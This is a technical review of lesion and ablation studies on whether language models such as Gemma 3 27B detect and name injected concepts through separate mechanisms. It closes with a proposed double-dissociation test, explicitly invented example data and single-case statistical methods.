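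Ablating the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on another task by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same area, but by only 2.5 points when they came from different areas. Ablating language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks outside language by about 0.5 points. Ablating formal reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0 points, while ablating neurons from the three reasoning areas lowered accuracy on language tasks by about 0.4 points. A single shared resource can't easily explain this crossed pattern. The results were weaker for social reasoning, where the difference between areas was not statistically significant.

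Testing each lesion on tasks that were not used to choose its neurons was good practice. Replacing a neuron's activity with its activity on a contrasting prompt is more questionable. A neuron that distinguishes singular from plural nouns may have nearly the same activity on "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Swapping those two values barely changes the model, so it may still do arithmetic correctly because the lesion had almost no effect on those prompts. When the values do differ, the replacement pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which exaggerates the deficit.

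Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model with mean and zero ablation, which don't have these problems. With mean ablation, the language neurons' effect on other language tasks fell from 19.6 to 6.2 points, but their effect on other areas was only 0.6 points. The formal reasoning neurons had an effect of 8.0 points on other formal reasoning tasks and 0.6 points on other areas. The dissociation remains, but the deficits are only about a quarter to a third as large as before.

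They also varied the size of the lesion, and larger lesions were less selective. As the lesion grew from 0.05% to 5% of neurons, the average loss within an area rose from 15.0 to 43.0 points, and the loss in other areas rose from 1.2 to 16.6 points. To illustrate the double dissociation, Han and colleagues show an answer about a rubber band written after each of two 5% lesions. The language lesion produced grammatical errors and correct physics, and the physics lesion did the reverse. The averages over many tasks are much better evidence than these two answers.

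The main omission is a random lesion. Lesioning neurons chosen for another area partly makes up for this, since they are equally numerous and lesioning them does little harm. But they are not matched for depth or for the size of the change the lesion causes, and the language neurons are unusual in including many from early layers. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion about a similar division. It compared the sets of components that five models used for grammatical tasks and for tasks such as reasoning. It found a separation between the two kinds of task when it tested whether the components for one task could perform another, but not when it measured how many components the tasks shared.

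In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) claims that models have separate mechanisms for detecting emotion in a text and naming the emotion, which is closer to the claim about injected concepts. Keeman trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. Even when the texts contained no emotion words, the classifiers scored 0.999 to 1.000, where 1 is perfect, at telling emotional texts from neutral ones. When choosing among eight emotions, their scores fell from nearly 1 with emotion words to between 0.933 and 0.989 without them.

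This is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because choosing among eight emotions is harder than detecting any emotion, and a detection score that close to perfect can stay the same even when much of the underlying information is lost. Keeman also disabled individual layers, but those tests compared texts with and without emotion words and didn't compare detection with naming.

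## What ablation has shown in Gemma 3 27B

The most direct lesion evidence on injected concepts comes from Macar and colleagues, who traced how Gemma 3 27B comes to report an injection and then disabled parts of that route. One lesion removed about three quarters of the model's detections but only a fifth of the cases where it correctly named the concept. They conclude that detecting and naming rely on largely distinct mechanisms. However, they chose the lesion's target for its influence on the words "yes" and "no", so the lesion may have impaired the model's ability to answer while leaving detection intact.

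Most of these experiments used injections at layer 37 with a strength of 4, and tested 500 concepts with 100 trials each. Gemma detected 38.2% of the injections, but the rate varied widely by concept. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It often detected vivid concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms, while irony and silk were among those it always missed. It raised no false alarms, but only on questions numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". If the question begins with "Trial 30", Gemma reliably claims to detect apples when nothing has been injected.

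### Which layers matter

When Macar and colleagues varied the injection layer, detection peaked in the middle layers, while forced identification kept rising towards the late layers. They take this as a sign that the two rely on mostly separate mechanisms. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B, but steering leakage could explain the late rise in identification in both models.

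Their other layer-based argument for separation is that concepts with high detection rates also have high identification rates only when the injection is in the middle to late layers. But if nearly every concept scores close to zero on one task, the scores can't correlate much, so a missing correlation at other layers is weak evidence of separation. At layer 37, where they did their ablations, detection and identification are correlated. Of the injections it detected, Gemma correctly named 46.9% for concepts it rarely detected and 66.1% for concepts it detected at least 90% of the time.

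Next they ablated the layers after the injection one at a time. Removing a layer's entire attention output hardly changed detection. They also examined the 50 attention heads that seemed to influence the answer most. Adding a head's output did not make a simple classifier any better at telling detected concepts from undetected ones. So no single head or attention layer is critical, but several could still serve the same function, which removing one at a time wouldn't reveal.

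The MLPs mattered more. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP with its average from uninjected runs lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. This MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised the rate of claimed detections when patched from an injected run into an uninjected one. Macar and colleagues repeated the ablations with forced identification, but they don't single out any layer whose ablation impairs naming without impairing detection.

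### Evidence carriers and gates

To find out what the layer 45 MLP contributes, they broke the MLPs down into transcoder features and scored each feature by its direct effect on the answer:

score = (d · u) × activity

Here d is the direction in which the feature writes, and u is the direction that raises the logit for "Yes" relative to "No". A feature with a negative score pushes the model towards "No". The candidate "gates" are the 200 features with the most negative scores, and they lie in layers 45 to 61.

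The highest-ranked gate is in layer 45. It is most active when nothing has been injected and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the experimenter adds the concept vector or subtracts it. A graph of the gate's activity against injection strength therefore looks like an upside-down V. So the gates push Gemma to answer no by default, and a strong enough disturbance in either direction weakens that push.

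A single feature can't produce this shape, so earlier features must contribute to it. Macar and colleagues looked for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and that write in directions that suppress the gates. They found hundreds of thousands, mostly in the layers just after the injection, and called them evidence carriers. Some are tied to particular concepts, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal changes of subject. Ablating all the carriers for the top gate roughly doubled its activity for the six concepts tested, which confirms that they normally suppress it.

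In this account, many weak signs of a disturbance add up in Gemma until they override its default answer of "no". Some of those signs are specific to the concept, so this differs from a detector that ignores content. Detection and identification could therefore use much of the same evidence early on and separate only later.

### The gate lesion

The central experiment reset the top gates to their uninjected values while the injection was still present, using 100 randomly chosen concepts with ten trials each. A similar experiment ablated increasing numbers of evidence carriers, up to about 441,000.

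A fall of ten percentage points is two-thirds of a 15% starting rate but one-fifth of a 50% starting rate, so the table also gives each change as a proportion of the starting rate and in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the success rate.

| Lesion | Task | Before | After | Proportion lost | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Detection | 39.5% | 10.1% | 74% | −1.76 |
| Gates | Forced identification | 57.7% | 46.2% | 20% | −0.46 |
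| Evidence carriers | Detection | 38.6% | 13.8% | 64% | −1.37 |
| Evidence carriers | Forced identification | 57.7% | 38.3% | 34% | −0.79 |

On either scale, ablating the gates harms detection nearly four times as much as it harms naming. The number of features ablated doesn't explain this, since ablating the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection. The gates are also partly sufficient for Gemma to report an injected thought. When their values from runs with an injection were patched into runs without one, Gemma claimed an injected thought on up to 25.1% of trials.

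This is a single dissociation, but naming also fell by 11.5 points, which is too much to be noise. The gates, or whatever else the lesion disturbed, therefore have some effect on naming too. As is often the case with single dissociations, detection may simply be the more fragile task, since Gemma scored lower on it than on forced identification before the lesion.

Ruling that out would require an ablation that impairs naming but spares detection, and Macar and colleagues don't describe one. Ablating the carriers harms naming more than ablating the gates does, but it also removes nearly two thirds of detections. That is unsurprising, because the carriers were chosen partly because their activity correlated with both scores.

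Detection is slightly better after the carrier lesion than after the gate lesion (13.8% against 10.1%), while naming is better after the gate lesion (46.2% against 38.3%). A single shared resource can't produce this crossed pattern. The undamaged model does better than both on each task, so the three conditions form a reversed association. But this is weak evidence for a second process. The difference in detection is 3.7 points, which would be about two and a half standard errors if all 1,000 trials in each experiment were independent, and they weren't, because each concept supplied ten of them. Even if the crossing is real, the second process could be just a readiness to say "no".

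Showing the model a picture comes closer to harming naming while sparing detection, although it isn't a lesion. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected one concept into Gemma at layer 33 while showing it a picture of something else. Gemma still reported an injection on 45% of trials, but it correctly reported both the pictured object and the injected concept on only 9%. The 9% understates how often it could name the concept, because a trial also failed if the model misnamed the picture or said the injected concept was in it.

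One abstract of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* states that identification relies on mechanisms in later layers that are largely distinct from those for detection. The abstract listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, omits this claim and gives three main findings, all about detection or introspection in general. The omission isn't a retraction, but it is consistent with the evidence, which comes mostly from experiments on detection.

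### Detection, or the word "no"?

The main weakness of the gate lesion is how its target was chosen. Macar and colleagues picked the gates because they push the answer towards "No". Restoring that push is bound to produce more answers of "No", regardless of what role the gates play, if any, in noticing an injection. Forced identification begins after the experimenter has written "yes", so features that influence only the choice between yes and no can have little effect on it.

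The experiment would have produced much the same results if Gemma recognised "bread" in the same way for both tasks and the lesion only stopped it from saying "yes".

The text that most strongly activates the gates makes this worry more serious. The top gate responds to phrases such as "can't say no" and "a resounding NO", and to questions answered with "No" on shopping websites. Another gate, in layer 50, responds just before the "no" in phrases such as "look no further" and "to no avail". These features seem to prepare the model to write "no" in many contexts, most of them unrelated to its internal state.

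The position of the ablation may also favour naming over detection. Macar and colleagues reset the gates only at the last token before the model starts writing, which is where it chooses between yes and no in the detection task. In forced identification, the gates may be working again by the time the model names the concept. But ablating the carriers with the same procedure still harmed naming, so position can't explain the whole difference between the tasks.

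A change of threshold would also produce numbers like these. In the imaginary 500-channel model with a single source of evidence, raising the threshold until false positives fell from 10% to 0.1% lowered detection by 1.89 in log-odds and left naming unchanged. The gate lesion lowered detection by 1.76. Gemma's false-positive rate can't separate the two explanations, because it was already zero and the lesion doesn't change control trials.

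Macar and colleagues found layer 45 by ablating every MLP before they scored any features, so its importance doesn't depend on how they chose the gates. But the detection score in that search also came from answers to a yes/no question, so an MLP that helped the model say "no" would have stood out just as clearly.

They also argue that detection is more than a fixed push towards "yes". If it depended on a single direction, a vector that triggered detection should stop doing so when reversed. They took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detects well, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's in each pair, and injected the difference in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected concepts.

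It doesn't rule out a loss of confidence. If any strong disturbance makes Gemma less confident in answers it normally gives firmly, both directions would weaken its default "no", and the gates would show the same upside-down V. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues provide some evidence against this, since their injections never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions. But counting changed answers can miss a smaller shift. A more sensitive test would record the gates' activity while the model answers such questions under injection. If that activity falls as much as it does when the model is asked about injected thoughts, the gates aren't specific to detecting them.

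### Measuring detection without yes or no

To settle the objection, researchers can repeat the same lesion and measure detection with answers that don't include "yes" or "no". Singh and colleagues used such answers in a prompt that tells the model to start its response with 1 for an injected thought, 2 for a manipulated prompt, and 3 for a control trial. The lesion test would need only two numbers, with their meanings swapped on half the trials.

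If resetting the gates reduces correct answers in this format about as much as it reduced "yes", the gates act before the model puts its answer into words. If the model still answers correctly, the reset affected the yes/no answer and there is no dissociation to explain. The researcher would have to keep the gates already chosen, because picking new ones for their effect on the number 1 would bring back the same problem.

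The closest existing experiment is in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). Zou, Sun and colleagues tested three smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B. They showed each model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked it for the affected word's label, or "none". They read the answer from the logits for the first token, so they didn't need a second model to grade it. They worked with the model's own attention heads rather than a transcoder, because a transcoder is a separately trained approximation and may not match what the model computes.

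In Gemma 3 12B, Zou and colleagues found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a position, and two "router heads" in a later layer that influence which position it reports. With its heads intact, the model answered "none" on 23.8% of injection trials. Returning the gate heads to their uninjected outputs raised this to 80.7%, while doing the same to the router heads raised it only to 38.2%. In another test, they started from an uninjected run and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at a different word. The model reported the router heads' word on 40.1% of trials and the gate heads' word on 4.9%.

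This is better evidence for two parts than anything Macar and colleagues found by ablation, because one set of heads mostly affects whether the model reports an injection and the other mostly affects the content of the report. But that content is the injection's position, and a model could locate an injection without identifying the concept as bread. Zou and colleagues also say that both sets affect how often the model reports a position, so the division isn't complete.

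The gate heads also have a version of the selection problem. The researchers chose them by training a selection of heads to make the model prefer "none" to any position. They used the digits 0 to 9 as labels, then tested the same heads with letters and number words, so the result doesn't depend on one set of labels. But "none" was always an option. Removing it and making the model pick a position would show whether the model can still locate the injection after the gate heads have been reset.

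The importance of attention here is consistent with its small role in Gemma 3 27B. Zou and colleagues inject at a single earlier word, so only attention can carry the signal to where the model answers. In the Gemma 3 27B experiments, the injection reaches that place directly.

### Improving detection with a trained vector

Macar and colleagues also tried to improve Gemma's reports by training a single vector, which they added to an MLP's output on every trial, whether or not a concept was injected. The target response was "Yes" followed by a report naming the concept on injection trials, and a denial on control trials. They trained the vector on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Added at layer 29, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and forced identification by 21.9, without any false alarms.

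They point out that detection improved when they placed the vector in any of a broad range of layers, but forced identification improved only in a narrower range. This would make sense if naming depended more on particular later components. The difference in size between the two improvements is harder to interpret, because detection must have started at 25.3% or lower to rise by 74.7 points, and naming probably had less room to improve.

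Their own analysis also suggests that the vector mostly changes how readily Gemma reports what it has already detected. The vector contains a general push towards "YES" that becomes prominent in layers 33 to 36, and it reduces the activity of the top gate. It roughly halved the length of answers to exam questions. It also made Gemma worse at another kind of self-knowledge. The model detected text that somebody else had written into its answer on 16.1% of trials, down from 36.3%. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a more assertive style of reporting.

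The joint rate, which requires both a detection and the right name, rose by 54.7 points, or about 73 extra correct identifications for every 100 extra detections. Information about the concept was apparently available for most of the injections that Gemma had previously denied. This fits an explanation in which detection and naming use the same evidence, and a bias against answering "yes" keeps some of it from being reported.

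The vector raises detection and the gate lesion lowers it, and both change detection more than naming. However large their effects are, they don't establish a double dissociation, which would also require an intervention that changes naming more than detection.

### One model at one stage of training

The gates seem to come largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Base Gemma can't tell injection trials from controls, and the upside-down V is much weaker in its version of the top gate. To find out which part of training is responsible, Macar and colleagues studied OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published copies from several stages of training.

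After OLMo learned to imitate good answers, it claimed an injection 11.5 points less often on injection trials than on controls. It began to discriminate between the two after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the earlier copy, using 5,000 ordinary pairs, it claimed an injection 14.4 points more often on injection trials than on controls. Training on the favoured answers alone didn't produce this discrimination, and swapping the favoured and rejected answers made discrimination worse. So the contrast between good and bad answers matters, even when none of the examples are about injected thoughts.

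Applying DPO, a form of preference training, to Gemma's base model produced an advantage of 4.6 points at best, compared with 38.2 in Google's finished model. Google's training must include something besides preference training that increases the advantage.

Forced identification doesn't need this training, since it improves with injection strength in base models as well. Base models, too, can therefore name some concepts whose presence they can't reliably report, and steering leakage is an obvious explanation for the naming. The result of the gate lesion is also specific to a particular trained version of Gemma, because the same lesion would have little to remove in a copy without working gates.

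Results from other models are another reason not to generalise from Gemma. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared how often models named the injected concept when asked about injected thoughts and when asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma 3 27B gave the exact word on 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts and on 3.3% when asked for the first word. In the four other models that followed the first-word instructions, asking about thoughts didn't help. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, gave the word less often when asked about thoughts (6.0% against 10.7%). Simple leakage therefore explains less of the naming in Gemma than it might in other models, although forced identification gives the model a stronger cue than asking for any word.

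Hahami and colleagues attribute the entire rise in "yes" answers under injection in Llama 3.1 8B to a general shift toward "yes". An ablation that lowered the rate of "yes" in that model would therefore not be evidence about detection.

Macar and colleagues chose Gemma partly because it did best on this task among the open models of similar size they had tried, and partly because Google had published transcoders for it. These are good reasons to study it first, but a model chosen for being unusually good at reporting injections may also report them in an unusual way. Anyone repeating the ablation in another model would first have to search for that model's gates.

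## A full test, with a worked example

Lesioning Gemma's gates provides at most half of a double dissociation. A team could look for the other half in an open model with existing methods. The hardest part is making the two tasks similar enough that a lesion can't impair only one of them because of an incidental difference.

### Predictions to write down first

Four accounts of the two capacities make different predictions, and the team should write them down before making any lesion.

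| Account | If a lesion abolishes detection | If a lesion abolishes identification |
|---|---|---|
| One capacity gives both answers. | Identification fails too. | Detection suffers too, and all results lie on one curve. |
| Identification depends on detection. | Identification fails too. | Detection can survive. |
| The capacities are separate. | Identification survives. | Detection survives. |
| Detection is genuine, but names come from leakage. | Names survive. | Detection survives. |

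The last account, Lederman and Mahowald's, makes the same predictions about lesions as the separate-capacities account, so the team has to test it in the undamaged model. They check whether the model chooses the right concept just as often when asked only what a passage brings to mind.

### Two tasks that differ only in the question

Each prompt contains two short, neutral passages and a numbered list of ten concepts. The team injects one of the ten concepts into every token of one passage, and the injection ends with that passage, well before the model answers. The prompt ends by asking either which passage contains the injection or which listed concept was injected. Chance accuracy is 50% for detection and 10% for identification.

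In the imaginary model with 500 channels, noise in any channel can spoil detection, but choosing among ten concepts involves only ten channels. A lesion that only added noise to the other 490 would therefore impair detection and spare identification. Showing the list of ten concepts in both versions encourages the model to consider the same ten for both questions and keeps the prompts equally long.

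The team injects into each passage in turn, as Hahami and colleagues did, and shuffles the list of concepts between repeats, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did. In both tasks, it treats the allowed answer with the highest logit as the model's answer.

The choice of labels also affects accuracy. In the ten-word test by Zou and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B found the injected word on 84% of trials when the labels were digits in order, but on only 39% when they were number words in shuffled order. Averaging over several kinds of label makes the result less dependent on one awkward format.

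A model may fail the test only because of the layer chosen for the injection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected vectors into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. It was right 89.6% of the time when they injected at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time six layers later. The team should therefore try many layers and strengths on both tasks, and choose a combination that keeps both scores well above chance and well below 100%.

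The OLMo result came from a base model, which also raises a doubt about forced-choice detection. Base versions of Gemma and OLMo can't tell injection trials from controls when they have to answer yes or no, so finding an anomaly known to be present may be easier than noticing one unprompted. The team should record the logits for "yes" and "no" on a separate set of trials and check that each lesion affects both measures of detection in the same way.

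Two checks by Zou and colleagues are worth copying because they take little work. In the first, they replaced a listed word with the concept word and injected nothing. None of their three models picked out the replaced word on more than about 11% of trials. But the question was about injections, so a model might have detected the odd word and rightly not reported it. In the second, they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. These produced no more reports than trials without an injection, which is evidence against those models having a simple detector that responds to any disturbance.

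### Finding the sites and making the lesions

The team splits 500 concepts into two halves, one to find lesion sites and the other to test them, and keeps close relatives, such as "bread" and "toast", in the same half. Zou and colleagues used three separate sets of 100 concepts for training, validation and testing, but they drew all 300 from the concepts whose position each model reported best. Choosing concepts by their score on one task would favour that task in a comparison of two, so the team should keep every concept or screen on both scores.

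To find the two sites, the team replaces the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time with its value from the uninjected run, at every token from the injection to the answer, and scores the model on both detection and identification. Site D is the layer whose replacement harms detection most relative to identification, and site I is the layer whose replacement harms identification most relative to detection. In Gemma 3 27B, the obvious first candidate for site D is the layer 45 MLP that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* singled out. Site I has no such candidate. If every layer that matters to one task also matters to the other, the team can search again among single heads, features or directions.

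Using the second half of the concepts, the team lesions each site at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the full dose. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends graded doses and comparison lesions that harm the model's overall performance equally.

The team matches its random lesions to those at sites D and I by perplexity, because lesions of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), disabling one part of attention in the early layers of Gemma 3 1B cut the average length of its answers from 27.4 to 2.9, while random lesions of the same size left it at 27.3. A random lesion that does no harm can't show whether the harm from the targeted one was selective.

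Measuring the information left inside the model helps to interpret a deficit. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the altered sentence from the model's activity just before it answered. When OLMo had been trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while OLMo itself was at chance. If a lesion at site D causes a deficit but a probe still finds the altered passage, the lesion has left the information in place and damaged the model's use of it. The probe must be tested on passages it wasn't trained on, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information. Even in an untrained network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled the labels.

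Finally, the team repeats the whole test in at least two other models, including the choice of layer and prompt, because the same prompt can affect models differently. A document about introspection improved detection in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' smaller Qwen model but lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### An invented result

Suppose the second half of the concepts gives these scores at the full dose. All the numbers are invented.

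| Condition | Detection | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 70% |
| Lesion D | 55% | 66% |
| Lesion I | 76% | 35% |

Here are the same three results as a state-trace plot, with identification increasing to the right and detection increasing upwards. The plot shows only their order, not the size of the differences between them.

| Detection | 35% identified | 66% identified | 70% identified |
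|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | | | Intact |
| 76% | Lesion I | | |
| 55% | | Lesion D | |

From left to right, detection falls from 76% to 55% and then rises to 80%. No curve that only rises or only falls can pass through all three points, so they form a reversed association. A single process can't produce this pattern if it affects each task in only one direction.

The choice of scale can't change this. Converting percentages to log-odds, d′ or any other scale that preserves their order would change the spacing between points but not their order along either axis. Scoring errors instead of correct answers would flip the plot, but the line through the points would still change direction.

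However, the evidence is stronger for one of the two turns than for the other. Lesions D and I differ by 21 points in detection and 31 in identification, which easily rules out a rising curve. A falling curve would mean that one process helps detection and harms identification. The only evidence against it is two four-point drops, in identification after lesion D and in detection after lesion I. At least one of these drops has to be real to rule out a falling curve.

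A weaker injection solves this problem if both scores are still rising with strength in that range. Suppose the intact model then scores 65% on detection and 45% on identification, 15 and 25 points below its scores at the normal strength. It is then no longer plausible that either score falls as the injection gets stronger over that range.

### The same lesion on a single curve

In a second invented data set, lesion I has exactly the same effect as before, but the conclusion is different.

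| Condition | Identification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion D, full dose | 14% | 55% |
| Lesion D, half dose | 25% | 68% |
| Lesion I, full dose | 35% | 76% |
| Weaker injection, no lesion | 42% | 77% |
| Lesion I, half dose | 49% | 78% |
| Lesion I, quarter dose | 61% | 79% |
| Intact | 70% | 80% |

Detection rises with identification across all the conditions in the table, including the weaker injection, so one curve fits them all. Lesion I therefore has the same effect as weakening the injection, and lesion D has a stronger effect of the same kind. A team that looked only at the full dose of lesion I would see identification halved and detection nearly unchanged, and might wrongly report a single dissociation.

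The curve is steep at first and then nearly flat, so the single dissociation looks like a resource artefact. The team stopped at a dose where detection still had more of the resource than it needed.

Real data would not be this orderly, because results one point apart can easily swap order by chance. The team should fit the rising curve that comes closest to all the points, then test whether the points deviate from it by more than sampling error can explain. In the first data set the deviation is far too large, because lesion D leaves identification at 66% instead of 14%.

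### Comparing the size of the deficits

The state-trace plot uses only the order of the scores. To say that a lesion harms one task *more* than the other, the team needs a common scale. In the first data set, lesion D lowers detection by 25 points and lesion I lowers identification by 35 points, but detection can't fall far below 50%, while identification can fall to 10%.

One solution is to ask how strong the signal would have to be to produce each score if both tasks used the same evidence. Suppose each passage has ten channels, one for each listed concept, and the injection raises the average of one channel by s standard deviations. For detection, the model chooses the passage that contains the highest of the 20 channels. For identification, it compares only the ten channels of the injected passage. Then

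identification = ∫ φ(x − s) Φ(x)⁹ dx

W = ∫ φ(x − s) Φ(x)¹⁹ dx

detection = W + (9 ÷ 19)(1 − W)

W is the probability that the injected channel is the highest of all 20. Otherwise, the highest is one of the 19 noise channels, nine of which belong to the right passage. Solving for s gives these signal strengths.

| Condition | s from detection | s from identification |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.18 | 2.09 |
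| Lesion D | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| Lesion I | 1.96 | 1.03 |

The intact model's two scores correspond to nearly the same signal strength, so the tasks are about equally demanding. Lesion D lowers signal strength by 1.53 for detection and 0.13 for identification, while Lesion I lowers it by 0.22 for detection and 1.06 for identification. Lesion D's main deficit is therefore larger than Lesion I's, although it looked smaller in percentage points.

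Converting the scores doesn't replace the plot. Lesion I has the same scores in the second data set, so it would look just as selective on the converted scale, even though a single curve accounts for all the results there. The conversion assumes a particular relationship between the tasks, while the plot assumes only that each score moves in one direction.

### Counting concepts, not trials

Repeated trials with the same concept are not independent, so running more of them shrinks the error bars without making the result more likely to hold for new concepts. Hahami and colleagues ran the model 770,000 times in their sentence-finding experiment but used only ten concepts.

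The width of the interval can depend heavily on whether trials are treated as independent. Zou and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B followed the router heads on 40.1% of trials. The 95% interval was 40.0% to 40.1% when they treated every trial as independent, but 31.0% to 47.4% when they resampled the ten positions in the list instead.

For this test, the team draws 250 concepts at random from the 250 in the second half, allowing repeats, and includes all of each concept's trials in every condition. It recalculates the scores, repeats the procedure 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

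A small drop is convincing only if the test uses enough concepts. Suppose lesion D lowers identification by four points on average, and its effect varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 250 concepts, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.5 to 6.5 points, which is good evidence that the drop is real. With 50 concepts, the interval would be about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

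### The lesion as a patient

Resampling the concepts shows whether a deficit is reliable, but a random lesion might have caused the same deficit. Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients, since some healthy people also do badly on one task and well on another. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray proposed comparing a single patient with a small control sample. Their method also suits lesions, with the lesion at site D treated as the patient and the matched random lesions as the controls.

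Undamaged copies of the model would be useless as controls because they are all the same. Bates and colleagues similarly point out that when healthy people score close to 100% on everything, their scores vary too little to show how damage affects performance on two tasks.

*Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia* studies people who have never been able to recognise faces well. It applies the definition in three parts. The patient must score significantly below the controls on one task, be unimpaired on the other, and show a significant difference between the two scores.

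People often leave out the last part, testing whether the two scores differ significantly. With 30 controls, a score counts as a deficit if it is more than about 1.73 standard deviations below average. If a lesion produced scores 1.8 standard deviations below average on detection and 1.6 below on identification, detection would count as impaired and identification as normal, though the two scores are almost the same. Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, simulated healthy people and found that the usual two-part rule often declared a dissociation where there was none. Requiring a significant difference between the scores kept such errors low.

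Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, give the formula for the test of a deficit on one task:

t = (y − m) ÷ [s √((n + 1) ÷ n)]

Here y is the patient's score, m and s are the average and standard deviation of the controls, and n is the number of controls. The result has n − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose 30 random lesions have these invented signal strengths, with a correlation of 0.6 between the tasks.

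| | Detection | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random lesions | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Lesion D, in standard deviations from the average | −4.50 | +0.27 |
| Lesion I, in standard deviations from the average | −0.13 | −3.95 |

For lesion D, the test on detection gives t = −4.50 ÷ √(31 ÷ 30) = −4.43, with a one-tailed p of about 0.00006. Its identification score is slightly better than that of the average random lesion. The remaining step is to test the difference between −4.50 and +0.27, using the revised standardised difference test:

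t² = [−b + √(b² − 4ad)] ÷ 2a

a = (1 + r)(1 − r²)

b = (1 − r)[4(n − 1)² + 4(1 + r)(n − 1) + (1 + r)(5 + r)]

d = −2(z₁ − z₂)² n(n − 1)² ÷ (n + 1)

Here r is the correlation between the tasks across the controls, and z₁ and z₂ are the patient's two standardised scores. With r = 0.6 and n = 30, a is 1.024 and b is about 1,423. The two scores differ by 4.77, which makes d about −37,000. So t is about 5.1, with 29 degrees of freedom and a two-tailed p of about 0.00002. The same steps for lesion I give a t of about 4.1 and a p of about 0.0003, and the two lesions dissociate in opposite directions.

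If r were 0.9, the gaps would be even more unusual. Anyone who writes their own code can check it against the example in *Revised Standardised Difference Test*, the published code for this calculation. Scores of −3.857 and −1.875, with 20 controls and a correlation of 0.68, should give a t of 2.30.

In that example, both scores are low enough to count as deficits. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* calls this a strong dissociation and reserves "classical dissociation" for cases where one score is normal. In a lesion study, a strong dissociation is weaker evidence than a classical one, since severe damage to a shared resource could easily harm both tasks by different amounts.

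The test's p-values become unreliable when a patient is very bad at both tasks. Rittmo and McIntosh report a simulation of cases eight standard deviations below average on both tasks, with no true dissociation, in which the test wrongly found one up to 35% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian version that handles such cases better. Lesions D and I each leave one score close to average, so the problem doesn't arise here, but a lesion that ruins the model's performance on both tasks could produce a false dissociation.

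The test also assumes that the controls' scores follow a bell curve, but lesion scores are often skewed. Without that assumption, the smallest p-value 30 random lesions can give is 1 in 31, and the team would need 999 random lesions to reach 1 in 1,000.

The more lesions the team tests on the second half of the concepts, the lower its p-value threshold should be. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* ran 56 such tests and accepted only p-values below 0.0009, which is 0.05 divided by 56. With 100 lesions, the threshold would be 0.0005, and both lesions in the example would still pass.

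### If identification depends on detection

A reversed association doesn't rule out a serial model, in which detection is the first stage and identification is the second. Suppose the intact model still scores 80% on detection and 70% on identification. A mild lesion of the first stage lowers these scores to 72% and 58%, and a severe lesion of the second lowers them to 79% and 30%. These invented scores form a reversed association, even though identification falls whenever detection does. Kadlec and van Rooij include this arrangement among those that a reversed association can't rule out, because both tasks use the first stage and only identification uses the second.

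The serial model can't explain good identification when detection is almost gone. In the main example, lesion D leaves detection at 55%, which corresponds to a signal strength of 0.65. If identification could use only what the first stage still provided, that signal would allow about 24% correct, but the tested model gets 66%. Detection therefore can't be a stage that identification depends on, unless the lesion damaged only the model's ability to report which passage had the anomaly. The probe, the yes/no logits and different labels would help rule that out.

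Zou and colleagues found something closer to a serial arrangement, although their model reported positions instead of concepts. They took runs of Gemma 3 12B without an injection and replaced the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection. The model then reported a position on 9.8% of trials, no more than the 12.2% without any replacement. When they also replaced the gate heads' outputs, the rate rose to 61.7%. Information about the injection's position therefore had little effect without the signal that there was an injection. The protocol's two questions don't allow "none" as an answer, so a similar result there would be better evidence for a serial arrangement.

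### If nothing comes apart

A null result can mean that detection and identification are one capacity. It can also mean that both mechanisms use the same components, that self-repair hid the damage, or that the test was too weak to find a real difference.

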